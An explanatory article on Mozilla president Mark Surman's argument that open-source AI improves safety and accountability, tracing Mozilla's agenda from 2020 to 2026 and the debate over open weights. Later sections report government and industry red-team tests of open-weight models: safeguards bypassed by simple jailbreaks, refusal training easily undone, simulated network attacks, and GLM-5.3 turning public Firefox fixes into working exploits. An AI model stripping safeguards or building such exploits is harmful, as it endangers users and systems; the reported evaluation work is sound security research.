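# Mark Surman and Mozilla's case for open-source AI as a means to safety and accountability

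## Trustworthy AI: Surman, Mozilla and the 2020 agenda

Mark Surman is the president of Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox web browser. He argues that AI systems which anyone can download, inspect and change are easier to correct and hold to account than systems that a few companies keep to themselves. In his view, openness makes AI safer, and it also keeps control of AI from concentrating in a few hands and makes developers answer for what they build. Mozilla adopted both claims fairly late. *Creating Trustworthy AI*, its first plan for AI, appeared in December 2020 and gave open-source software a minor place. It dealt with consumer products such as search engines and social networks rather than the catastrophic risks that now recur in the dispute over open models.

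### Surman and Mozilla

The Mozilla project began in 1998 and created its foundation in 2003. According to Mozilla's annual report, *State of Mozilla 2025*, the foundation owns and controls several businesses whose earnings help fund its charitable work. The best known is the Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox. The browser has about 200 million monthly users and brought in $658.5 million in 2024, most of it from search deals, mainly with Google. The smaller businesses include the makers of the Thunderbird email program, the AI company Mozilla.ai and the investment fund Mozilla Ventures.

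Surman joined Mozilla in 2008 and spent more than a decade building up its philanthropic side, according to his biography in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Taking Open Source Into the AI Era*. Since 2021 he has led Mozilla's reorganisation around AI. For years he was both president and executive director of the foundation. In 2024 Nabiha Syed, previously chief executive of the news organisation The Markup, became executive director and took over the advocacy and grant-making programmes. Surman announced the change in Mozilla Foundation's *Growing our movement — and growing Mozilla — to shape the AI era* and became full-time president, a role that includes growing the whole group. He now speaks for an organisation that both campaigns on AI and invests in it.

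### Open and closed models

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, test it as they like and train it further, instead of having to use it through the developer's service on the developer's terms.

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. With OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, people send text over the internet and get text back, and OpenAI can change, restrict or withdraw the model at any time. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Meta did not publish the data it trained Llama 2 on, and the model's licence restricts some uses.

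In the strict sense, AI is open source only if anyone is free to use, study, modify and share the system and has the materials to do so. GPT-NeoX-20B, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, comes close because EleutherAI released the training code and training data as well as the weights. Releasing more than the weights matters for accountability, because an outsider with only the weights can find out that a model behaves badly but will have trouble tracing the fault to its training data.

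Many people, including Mozilla's own staff, use "open source" loosely for both kinds. *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* (Surman, Bdeir et al., 2024) lists GPT-NeoX-20B among the models that reflect open-source values better than Meta's do, but the same list includes Mixtral 8x7B from the French company Mistral, which kept the model's training data private.

### What *Creating Trustworthy AI* proposed

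Becca Ricks, a Mozilla researcher, wrote the 2020 paper with Surman. It grew out of 18 months of conversations and a draft that Mozilla opened to public comment in May 2020. When Mozilla announced the final version, it described the paper as an action plan more than research, and said that the $20 million or more it spent each year on movement building would now go towards trustworthy AI.

Mozilla took the term "trustworthy AI" from an expert group advising the European Union. In the paper's introductory notes, the Mozilla Foundation defines it as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust", meaning technology that considers accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being. Agency is people's control over what a product does to them and with their data. Accountability means that a company faces consequences when its system discriminates, misuses data or causes other harm. The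 word "demonstrably" implies that a company's assurance is not enough and that someone outside the company must be able to check it. Surman's later case for openness builds on that idea, although in 2020 he and Ricks did not yet conclude that such checks required public weights.

Mozilla defined AI very broadly, to include everything from simple algorithms to machine-learning systems and the people who maintain them. It focused more narrowly on general-purpose internet products for a mass audience, such as social networks, ride-sharing apps, smart-home devices, and lending and hiring platforms. It excluded government surveillance, facial recognition by police and automated weapons. Mozilla chose this focus partly because of its own expertise and partly because of its theory that new tools often become normal in consumer products before governments adopt them for more serious purposes.

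Within that field, the Mozilla Foundation's executive summary of the paper sets out seven challenges:

- monopoly and centralisation, since only a handful of companies have the resources to build AI;
- data privacy and governance, since developers often collect and share people's data invasively;
- bias and discrimination, which fall hardest on marginalised communities;
- accountability and transparency, since many companies do not reveal how their systems work;
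- industry norms, since companies ship products fast and rarely question the assumptions inside them;
- exploitation of workers and the environment, from low-paid data work to energy use;
- safety and security, since attackers may exploit AI systems in increasingly sophisticated ways.

(The web page that presents the paper, Mozilla Foundation's *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (2020), shows eight entries because it splits the one on workers and the environment.) Monopoly is first on the list and has remained central to Mozilla's position. Safety is last and refers specifically to attackers abusing AI systems. The paper did not set out to answer whether a very capable model might escape its developers' control or help somebody build a weapon.

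Ricks and Surman proposed four levers to meet the challenges, each with four outcomes that would count as progress. The table lists two outcomes for each lever, with the work Mozilla was then doing or promising.

| Lever | Outcomes that would count as progress | Mozilla's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Industry norms | Best practices emerge and change how companies build AI; diverse groups take a meaningful part in design | Ethics teaching with computer science professors at 17 US universities |
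| New products | Transparency becomes a feature of many AI products; investors support other business models | Funding for data trusts and data co-operatives; open speech software and datasets |
| Consumer demand | People think more critically about what they use; citizens press companies to answer for their AI | A buyer's guide to privacy; campaigns aimed at Facebook, YouTube, Amazon and others |
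| Regulation | Authorities enforce existing laws such as the EU's data protection rules more widely; regulators get the data they need to scrutinise AI | Advice to governments, with Europe and Africa as priorities |

The levers depend on one another. Consumers cannot choose a better product until somebody makes one, and Mozilla did not expect consumer pressure to change the market enough without new laws and firmer enforcement of existing ones. The programme was ordinary consumer protection and competition policy, with Mozilla, a non-profit technology company, supplying some of the products.

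### The Firefox precedent

Mozilla's confidence in the programme came from the history of the browser. In the late 1990s Microsoft, through Internet Explorer, had a near-monopoly on access to the web. Mozilla responded with an open-source browser, which became Firefox. According to Surman and colleagues, Firefox restored competition and raised standards of privacy, security and features across the industry. The 2020 summary briefly cites the same period as proof that the whole computing environment could change again, since it had already moved from a single desktop platform to the open web.

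The Firefox story shows only that an organisation with open code and a public mission can weaken a monopolist's hold on a market, and that this may also benefit people who never use its product. It applies less well to building AI models. Programmers can write a browser with little more than their own labour, but Surman and colleagues put the price of a single advanced AI chip at up to $30,000 and note that training a model like GPT-4 takes thousands of them. They ask governments to pay for public computing capacity, which Firefox never needed. The story also doesn't settle the question of misuse, because a capable model in the wrong hands can endanger people who don't use it, whereas a flawed browser mostly endangers its user.

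*State of Mozilla 2025* draws a different lesson from the same history. It attributes Mozilla's success to building an ecosystem in which openness could thrive, and plays down Mozilla's own place in the browser market. This account suits an organisation that does not expect to train a leading model itself.

Open models barely figure in the 2020 agenda, and open-source AI appears in none of the sixteen outcomes in the executive summary. Open software and data come under the second lever, where Mozilla promised AI building blocks that anyone could use and improve, beginning with DeepSpeech, a speech-recognition engine, and Common Voice, a collection of voice recordings donated by volunteers. For transparency, Ricks and Surman mainly wanted products to come with explanations for users, and platforms to give data and documentation to researchers and regulators, all of which a company can do while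 keeping its model weights secret. Ricks and Surman also warned that transparency needs to be accompanied by mechanisms for accountability.

### How open source became the central aim

Mozilla began work on a new strategy in mid-2021 and set up Mozilla Ventures, its first venture fund, in 2022. In November of that year, ChatGPT appeared and turned large language models into a mass-market product. Mozilla set up Mozilla.ai in 2023, putting $30 million into it in March. In a *Fortune* article launching the company, Surman (2023) and a co-author described it as a start-up and a community that would help build an open-source, trustworthy set of AI tools, starting with a "trust layer" on top of existing language models. They gave the dominant companies only a small part in the solution. In October 2023 Mozilla published the Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness, which applied the same argument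 to the debate over AI safety.

Mozilla's position changed fully in February 2024, when Surman, Ayah Bdeir and three other authors published an update of the 2020 paper. They kept the four levers and made openness central to all of them. They wrote that Mozilla had come to believe since 2020 that people will have little agency over AI, and companies will seldom be held accountable for it, unless developers work in the open and newcomers can enter the market. Their reason was that leading AI companies had stopped publishing their research and begun selling access to closed models, while large technology firms had bought influence over newer companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic by investing in them. Between 2020 and 2024, the worry shifted from a few platforms using AI carelessly on their customers to a few companies deciding who could build AI at all.

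The 2020 paper asked for stronger regulation and better enforcement. The update still did, and welcomed the EU's AI Act, but added that rules must protect openness and leave room for challengers. It opposed licensing for large language models and accused the makers of closed models of dwelling on hypothetical catastrophes while neglecting harms like bias and discrimination. It presented its position as that of "AI realists", distinct from both people who want no regulation and people who see AI as a threat to human existence.

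The update also claimed that openness would help to reduce catastrophic risks as well as everyday ones, a claim the 2020 paper had not needed. It offered little support beyond experience with earlier technologies and the observation that people can abuse closed models too. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that releasing the weights of a dangerous model leaves the public safer than withholding them. The update extended an agenda designed for recommendation algorithms and smart speakers to a much harder question, without the stronger evidence that question required.

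In the update, Surman and colleagues acknowledge that when Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, researchers found that it had no content filters and would give instructions for making bombs and for self-harm. Mistral's founder replied that safety was the job of those who build applications on a model. Surman and colleagues do not endorse that answer. They concede that openness alone will not make a model trustworthy, that companies can capture open-source projects for their own ends, and that the field had not agreed on what "open" meant for AI or on the right guardrails for a release.

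Mozilla's spending was still modest at the time of the update. Mozilla Ventures had put $4 million into young companies, several of which sold tools for checking AI systems or verifying images and did not build models. Mozilla's strategy for 2026 to 2028, dated June 2025, was more ambitious (Mozilla, 2025). It made open-source AI the first of three pillars, with the stated goal that it should eventually win against "Big AI". The foundation's charitable programmes, which had concentrated on the downsides and risks of technology, were to move resources towards building AI in the public interest. Mozilla acknowledged in the strategy that, after years of advocacy, it had yet to become a player in its own right in open-source AI. It planned to supply the layer that makes other people's models easy to combine and use, much as Linux distributions did for earlier free software. It listed as one threat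 that large US companies and Chinese developers might stop releasing open models, which would make the strategy obsolete.

In January 2026 the press reported the plan under the name Surman and Mozilla had given it, the "rebel alliance". This was a loose coalition of open-source developers, start-ups and public-interest technologists, with Mozilla as both member and investor. Coverage focused on the $1.4 billion figure. *Mozilla Mobilizes $1.4 Billion Rebel Alliance to Challenge AI Giants*, an article on the trade site Techstrong.ai, described Mozilla as using its reserves to fund an ecosystem of open-source AI. Mozilla invited that reading by writing in its annual report that it was focusing its reserves on shifting the balance of power. But $1.4 billion is Mozilla's entire reserve, built up over decades. According to the same report, Mozilla expected to spend about $650 million in 2026,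 some 80% of it on core products such as Firefox and Thunderbird. The remaining fifth, roughly $130 million, was for trustworthy and open-source AI, and it had to cover AI features in Mozilla's own products, investments in start-ups, grants and fellowships.

That money also gives Mozilla a stake in the outcome. Its venture fund holds shares in more than ten open-source AI companies, including Hugging Face, which runs the main site where developers publish open models. Surman is therefore an interested party, as are the closed-model companies he criticises, though this does not make his argument wrong.

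Surman (2026), in *Mozilla President*, another opinion article for *Fortune*, again presented the alliance as a way to break the largest companies' grip on AI. In July 2026 Mozilla published its first report on open-source AI. According to Hogg (2026), in *What tech leaders should take from Mozilla's inaugural open source AI report*, its message to businesses was that open-source AI is ready for use and that competition has moved to the "harness", the software that connects a model to tools and data. In September Mozilla (2026) announced a partnership with Mistral, whose unfiltered model had been a concern in the 2024 update. Firefox users who turn on an AI panel beside the page they are reading can now choose a Mistral model to run it. Downes (2026), in *Mozilla and Mistral*, quotes Mozilla's chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, as justifying the deal on the grounds that a handful of closed-model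 companies might otherwise control the browser, the search engine, the AI model and the services that connect them.

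## The 2023 joint statement and what "open" means

In the autumn of 2023 the British government was preparing an international summit on AI safety, and many supporters of open models feared that restrictions would follow. Ministers, company executives and researchers met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The government had limited the agenda to "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and those that would soon succeed them. Michael Frank's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, for the Washington think tank CSIS, sorts the discussions into four kinds of risk: misuse, mainly by non-state actors; unexpected capabilities; loss of human control; and harm from AI's spread through society.

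The organisers put open-source AI on the agenda twice, once under unpredictable advances and once under national policy, alongside licensing. Under a licensing scheme, a developer would need a government's permission to build or release a large model. A limit on release could forbid publishing the weights of some models altogether. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, LeCun, then Meta's head of AI research, warned on Twitter that regulating open AI research could leave a few companies in control of the industry, which he considered the most dangerous outcome.

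### What happened at Bletchley

Delegates discussed open models warily. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries agreed with the session chairs, the group on unpredictable advances acknowledges that open models help transparency and research. It adds that nobody can withdraw an open model after release, even if it turns out to have dangerous capabilities, and asks for more discussion of how to balance the benefits and risks. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reports that the group's chair, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had benefited from open-source software as a young computer scientist but doubted that the same approach could continue for very large models. China's vice minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, by contrast, called for AI on open-source terms. Frank found general scepticism about open models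 among the delegates, almost all of it directed at Meta's Llama 2.

Surman still resented this 15 months later. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, given during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, he said that at Bletchley open source had been "wrongly and cynically painted as the bad guy". That fairly describes the mood Frank and ITPro reported, but it overstates what the summit did. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit confirmed governments and organisations* lists Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) reports that on the second day governments and companies, including Meta and Mistral, agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after deployment. They announced no licensing scheme and no limit on publishing weights. The point about withdrawal was also true, and a person could raise it without cynicism.

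### The text of the statement

Camille François of Columbia University drafted Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* with Surman and Ayah Bdeir, then at Mozilla, on the eve of the summit. More than 1,800 people eventually signed it, according to the Columbia Institute of Global Politics' *Openness as Antidote* (2026). The statement is under 400 words and cites no studies.

The statement's signatories begin by accepting that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. They reply that both things also happen with proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer. Mozilla's 2024 update relied on the same two points. The reply does not address whether people would misuse an open model more often or to worse effect than a closed one, and a decision about release depends on that. The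 claim about scrutiny generalises from earlier technologies, mostly software, where maintainers can fix flaws they learn of and users have good reason to install the fixed version. But someone who has downloaded a model to abuse it has no reason to accept a safer version.

In the statement's best-known sentence, the signatories call it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight, proprietary control of the most important models is the "only path" to protection from society-scale harm. Because of the word "only", a person could accept the sentence and still believe that developers should withhold the weights of a few very dangerous models, and that outside scrutiny is valuable for all the rest. The sentence rules out relying on secrecy and the good conduct of companies alone, but it does not settle the harder cases.

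The statement then warns that a rush towards "the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power and so hurt competition and innovation. The signatories do not say which kind is wrong, but they do not oppose regulation as such, and they say open models can improve policy making. They also call openness and transparency "essential ingredients" of safety, security and accountability. This is a more modest claim than the closing slogan that openness is "an antidote, not a poison", because an essential ingredient may still be far from enough.

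The signatories want investment in a range of approaches, "from open source to open science", with three aims:

- to speed up the understanding of AI's capabilities, risks and harms through independent research and the sharing of knowledge;
- to increase public scrutiny and accountability by helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems;
- to lower the barriers for new companies and groups that want to build AI responsibly.

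These aims require different kinds of openness. A researcher who wants to know why a model is biased needs its training data. A regulator could inspect a closed model if the law gave it access. A start-up mainly needs weights it can use under a permissive licence and enough computing power to run them.

The statement sets no standard for releasing a model, such as tests that a developer should complete first, and no threshold of capability or risk above which the weights should stay private. It also leaves "open" undefined. The signatories mention the debate over that word and say the debate should speed up experiments with openness instead of delaying them. A government official who agreed with the whole statement would still not know whether to permit a particular release, although a short letter meant to influence a summit could hardly have settled these questions.

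### Who signed, and what they disagreed about

The statement was most impressive for the breadth of its support. Its signatories included known critics of the technology industry such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and the researcher Deborah Raji. Academics such as Alondra Nelson and Arvind Narayanan also signed, as did the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, and two serving ministers, Jean-Noël Barrot of France and Audrey Tang of Taiwan.

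Other signatories had a commercial stake. LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta signed, as did three people from Mistral, including its chief executive, Arthur Mensch. Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also signed. Eight of the first 82 people on Mozilla's list are listed with an affiliation to Mozilla or its venture fund.

The joint statement's phrase "the wrong kind of regulation" was vague enough that people who wanted different policies could sign it. During the summit, a group of civil-society participants published another statement, AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues*, which called for enforceable rules in place of voluntary measures. It sought laws requiring independent testing of AI systems at every stage of development and deployment, legal liability for harm, and new powers for regulators to impose sanctions. François, Raji, Nelson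 and Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who had chaired one of the summit's sessions, signed both documents. LeCun, whose public warnings were about regulation itself, signed only the one on openness.

The joint statement acknowledges "different, and sometimes divergent, perspectives" on how developers should manage and release open-source AI. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) later described some of the positions in the wider movement. Some people favour staged release, in which a developer gives a model first to testers and then gradually to everyone. After the testing, they may well conclude that the weights should stay private. Others care more about openness in parts of the system besides the model, and still others want every part to be as open as possible.

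The 1,800 signatures show that resistance to exclusive corporate control reached far beyond the companies that would profit from open models, which makes it hard to dismiss as lobbying. But nobody asked the signatories whether it was safe to publish the weights of the most capable models, so their signatures are not evidence that they thought it was.

### "A Third Way on AI"

A week after the summit, Surman and François were more specific in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI*. They complained that the public debate offered a choice between "unbridled optimism, or existential fear", and proposed a middle path that would weigh AI's actual risks and benefits. They named well-designed regulation, open markets and open source as the three tools for pursuing it.

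On regulation they were closer to the civil-society critics than to LeCun. They wanted rules that protect people from harm and hold companies accountable for causing it, and they praised President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on 30 October, for addressing present risks such as discrimination while still examining longer-term ones. They were less encouraged by the summit. They thought it had relied on self-regulation by AI companies, which in their view "isn't really governance at all", and had hinted at support for licensing large language models, which they opposed because they expected it to strengthen the biggest firms. For these two drafters, at least, licensing was the "wrong kind of regulation". They also wanted stronger enforcement of competition law and new powers to act before a dominant company absorbs its rivals.

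Surman and François called open source neither "a silver bullet nor a danger" and warned that companies can twist it to consolidate their power, a more cautious position than the joint statement's "antidote". But they went further than the statement when they wrote that internet history shows proprietary technologies to be "just as likely to be abused". The statement had claimed only that people abuse both, and Surman and François offered no figures to show that abuse is equally likely.

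The middle position is also further from the middle than its name suggests. Surman and François treated fears of extinction mainly as a threat to open source. They called the fears "speculative" and objected to using them as grounds for shutting down open models. They did not say what evidence would persuade them that a developer should keep a model closed. But they asked for time to work out "responsible release", and welcomed a clause in Biden's order telling the US Department of Commerce to collect views on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights.

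### A vocabulary for openness

On 29 February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 people for the first Columbia Convening to work out what "open", which the joint statement had left undefined, should mean for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build many different products. Two weeks earlier, Moez Draief, the managing director of Mozilla.ai, had told the news site Axios that openness was a spectrum, not a simple choice between open and closed (*"Open" software needs an AI rethink*, 2024). The participants reached much the same view. Of the 44 participants Mozilla lists, 19 had been among the statement's first 82 signatories and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the vocabulary is largely the work of people already sympathetic to openness.

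"Open" is hard to define for a model because a model has no exact equivalent of source code. Programmers write ordinary software as readable text, and anyone with that text can study the program, change it and build a new version. Developers can change a model's behaviour by training its weights further, which makes the weights look like source code. But the weights are also the product of training on a particular dataset, and nobody can read them as instructions, so they resemble a finished program whose source is missing. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024), the paper that came out of the convening, reports that experts disagree about whether the original training data counts as part of the source.

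They divide an AI system into parts and ask how open each part is, rather than choosing a side. The model consists of datasets, code and weights. The infrastructure below it includes chips and the software that drives them. The product above it is what people use, including its interface and standing instructions to the model. Any part can have its own documentation, licences and safeguards. Each part can be more or less open, so two models that are both called "open" may have little in common.

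A developer might publish only a model's final weights, the code needed to run them and a brief description. By contrast, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released its language model OLMo in February 2024 with the materials used to make it.

| Part of the system | Weights-only release | OLMo | What the extra material allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | None | The full training data | Looking for bias or hateful text, and tracing faults to the data |
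| Code | Code to run the model | Training and evaluation code as well | Repeating the training and the developer's tests |
| Weights | The final version | The final version and more than 500 snapshots from during training | Studying when and how an ability or a fault appeared |
| Documentation | A brief description | Training logs and detailed records | Checking the developer's account of how it built the model |
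| Surrounding system | The choice of whoever deploys the model | The choice of whoever deploys the model | No difference |

A release's openness depends partly on its licences, which can differ for the data, code and weights. If the licence on the weights forbids some uses, the release is less open than the same files would be under a standard open-source licence.

Some benefits also depend on several parts being open together. *Technical Readout* (Marda, 2024), a summary of the convening's technical discussions, gives the example of reproducible research, which may require code, data and weights. Releasing half of the parts may therefore bring much less than half of the benefit. This weakens any defence of a weights-only release that cites the accountability of fully documented models. Surman distinguished between the two kinds of release in the 2025 interview, where he compared Llama and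 DeepSeek to a street hotdog whose contents the buyer does not know, and named OLMo as an example of a fully open model.

OLMo's extra material makes much less difference to misuse. Both releases let anyone download the weights, and Basdevant and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. More complete openness therefore strengthens the argument about accountability but doesn't address the main worry at Bletchley.

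Their answer to that worry is in the last row of the table. They regard safety as a property of the whole system, since a model has no information about who is using it or for what, whereas the product around it can include filters and monitoring. They therefore distinguish open models from open AI systems, which may add safeguards that the model lacks or introduce risks of their own. This works well for a company that wants to offer a safe chatbot, but less well when someone downloads a model to misuse it, because that person also decides whether to add the safeguards.

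### From description to rules

In 2026 *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine, published *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, a new version of the framework by François and colleagues. It keeps the main ideas of the 2024 paper and, like that paper, deliberately gives no definitive list of requirements for openness. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI*, written by one of the co-authors, says that the framework does not set one correct level of openness for every system, and that developers, researchers and regulators should weigh the trade-offs case by case.

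Other groups have tried to define "open". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, took part in the convening but was writing its own definition for AI. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), version 1.0 of that definition requires the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it, all under open-source licences. Surman described it more strictly in his 2025 interview, as requiring enough transparency to retrain the model on the same data. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework has three classes. The lowest, "Open Model", covers the minimum that people need to use a model, and the highest requires every component. All three require open licences, so a weights-only release with restrictions on use would not qualify even for the lowest.

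OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026*, from a British open-technology organisation, concludes that the definition failed to gain support and that measuring components separately is probably the better approach. The lawyers Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) similarly replace "open source AI" with "open spectrum AI" in *Untangling AI Openness*. A spectrum describes real models better than a strict definition does, but it makes it harder to say that a company is wrong to call its model open source, because almost any release is open to some degree. A law that gives lighter duties to open developers also needs to define who qualifies.

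The convening did produce some policy advice. *Policy Readout* (Tiwari, 2024) lists the benefits and drawbacks of opening each part. Open datasets, for example, let outsiders look for bias but may expose personal information. Its recommendations include legally required risk assessments for certain AI applications before they are widely used, and independent audits that should eventually become binding. These are firmer than anything in the joint statement, but they too set no threshold for withholding weights. In an appendix to the 2024 paper, Basdevant and colleagues list the questions people still disagreed on, including whether developers should open-source the most advanced models at all, and what to do when anyone with the weights can remove a model's guardrails. Mozilla and Columbia later held a second convening on safety.

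## Does openness make AI safer?

The signatories of the joint statement gave their reasons for calling openness an antidote in a few lines. Set out as an argument, the reasons are:

1. People abuse closed technology too, so keeping a model private does not prevent misuse.
2. Outsiders who have access to a technology find its flaws and do research that its maker would not do.
3. Somebody then fixes what they find.

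All three are broadly true of ordinary software, but AI models differ from it at each step, and most of all at the last.

### Abuse of closed models

People abuse closed models, but a government deciding whether to allow a release needs to know what researchers call its marginal risk, the harm it would add beyond what people could already do with closed models and other existing tools. Publishing a model's weights adds little risk if a criminal can get the same help from a textbook or a closed chatbot. It adds more if an equally able closed chatbot would refuse, or if its developer would notice and shut the account. The baseline also changes over time, so the tenth open-weight model with a dangerous ability adds hardly any risk, even if the first added a great deal.

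Defenders of open models used this idea early. In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, joined nearly 50 signatories in a letter to the US Commerce Department, which was collecting views on open weights under President Biden's executive order (Mozilla 2024). The signatories asked the department to compare open models with closed ones, and cited researchers at Stanford and Princeton who had stressed how little evidence there was of new risks. In its own submission, Mozilla argued that openness advances safety by supporting research, independent scrutiny and regulatory oversight. Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* quotes the submission's warning that rash decisions could do "irreparable damage" to open-source AI.

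The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, received 332 comments and published its findings in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report uses marginal risk as its test and concludes that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA advised the government to leave open models alone for the time being, track how far they trailed closed ones, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. Mozilla welcomed the focus on marginal risk. NTIA's conclusion justified caution about new rules in 2024, but it did not confirm that openness makes AI safer. NTIA also saw a weakness in waiting for evidence, which might appear only after someone had built or released a dangerous model.

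There is now much more evidence on cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested leading open-weight models in the summer of 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its safeguards did little to hinder the testers. One long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models.

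In July AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due to be released. They had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best closed American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result applies to small, badly protected systems. Four closed models that were already public had completed the same attack, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten.

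A criminal looking for the strongest tool would therefore still prefer a closed model, provided its safeguards didn't stop them from using it. Most of the risk that open weights add comes from the lack of dependable safeguards. In August Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never succeeded against the protected versions of Claude. These researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, but the government testers also found that safeguards on open-weight models barely hindered them.

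It is less clear how much damage has followed. Much of the dispute concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated attacks unaided. Some weeks after GLM-5.3 appeared, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos's weights had become public in April. He expected more incidents, but thought they would continue existing trends at a faster pace. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. More disclosures could mean that attackers are gaining or that defenders are finding flaws sooner. The tests by AISI and CAISI also covered only cyberattacks, so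 they don't show what open weights add to the risk of biological weapons.

### What outsiders can learn from weights

The joint statement's claim about scrutiny comes from software, where programmers can read the source code. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, but an outsider who downloads them can run experiments, measure what happens inside the model, and change parts of it to see the effect. This is slower and less certain than reading code, and it can miss faults that appear only in unusual circumstances, but it reveals much more than typing questions into a chatbot.

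Mozilla and Columbia took up the question at their second convening, which brought more than 45 experts to San Francisco on 19 November 2024. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports the results and includes Gemma Scope among its examples. Gemma Scope is a public set of tools for breaking down the internal activity of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models into features that people can more easily interpret. This requires access to that activity.

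They also give the example of testing content filters. A filter might score each message for how harmful it seems and block everything above a cut-off. A stricter cut-off catches more harmful messages but also blocks more innocent ones. To compare two filters fairly, a tester needs the scores to work out both error rates at every cut-off. Many closed services return only a verdict, which makes this comparison impossible. François and colleagues add that developers who run their own copy of a model do not have to worry that its maker will change it without warning and disrupt the protections they have built around it.

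These are real gains for research, but a developer could deliver some of them without publishing the weights. It could return scores to its customers or, as NTIA mentions, lend the weights to vetted researchers. Closed models can also be tested without their safeguards, as AISI and CAISI did with the American models they used for comparison in their joint tests of Kimi K3. But such access depends on the developer's consent or a law that compels it. Open weights let researchers do the same work even if the company has never heard of them or would rather avoid them.

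François and colleagues also admit large gaps. They found few safety tests for languages other than English or for models that handle images and sound. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had weak defences against hostile instructions that attackers plant in the material they read. The people most affected by AI's harms had too little say. Openness makes it possible to build safeguards, but someone has to do the work and pay for it. Closed models usually come with some filters, whereas a developer who builds on open weights must assemble them from tools that often duplicate one another and do not work together.

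The convening focused on accidents and on misuse by unskilled people, and left out attacks by skilled and determined adversaries. François and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the debate over open models dwells on malice and neglects careless use, which causes many of today's harms. They cite medical transcription software that inserted imaginary treatments into patients' records. Their argument is fair for everyday products, where outside scrutiny probably helps most. But the omission means that Mozilla's most detailed work on openness and safety does not answer critics who worry about capable attackers.

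### Whether anyone can fix what they find

When outsiders find a flaw in an open model, its developer can correct the next version, and companies that use the current one can add a filter or switch to a better model. Honest users have good reason to make these changes. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies or update them centrally, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. AISI contrasts this with closed models, whose developers can watch for abuse, improve safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model.

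Developers could answer much of this objection if they could build safeguards that survived later changes to the weights. But AISI calls training a model to refuse harmful requests "often easily reversible" once the weights are public. Several measures could reduce the risk, especially in combination, including changes to how developers train a model, audit it and give people access to it, though AISI says that none of the current approaches guarantees safety.

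The claim that people fix what they find works better for the software that AI systems attack. Defenders with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But fixes take time to reach users, and because the code of Mozilla's own browser, Firefox, is public, a security fix can be visible before users receive the version that contains it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each of six recent Firefox versions came out. It produced working attacks on all six, which could steal a user's files if the user visited a hostile web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of research spending on the Firefox experiments. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed.

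Publishing the fixes helped the attacker, at least for a few days. But the researchers also told Mozilla about another flaw that their most recent attacks relied on, and Mozilla fixed it in its 27 October release. Ament and colleagues recommend releasing updates faster and keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. Even a committed open-source project may therefore be safer if it briefly keeps fixes secret. The researchers do not recommend closed code as a lasting defence, because AI is getting better at reconstructing readable code from compiled programs.

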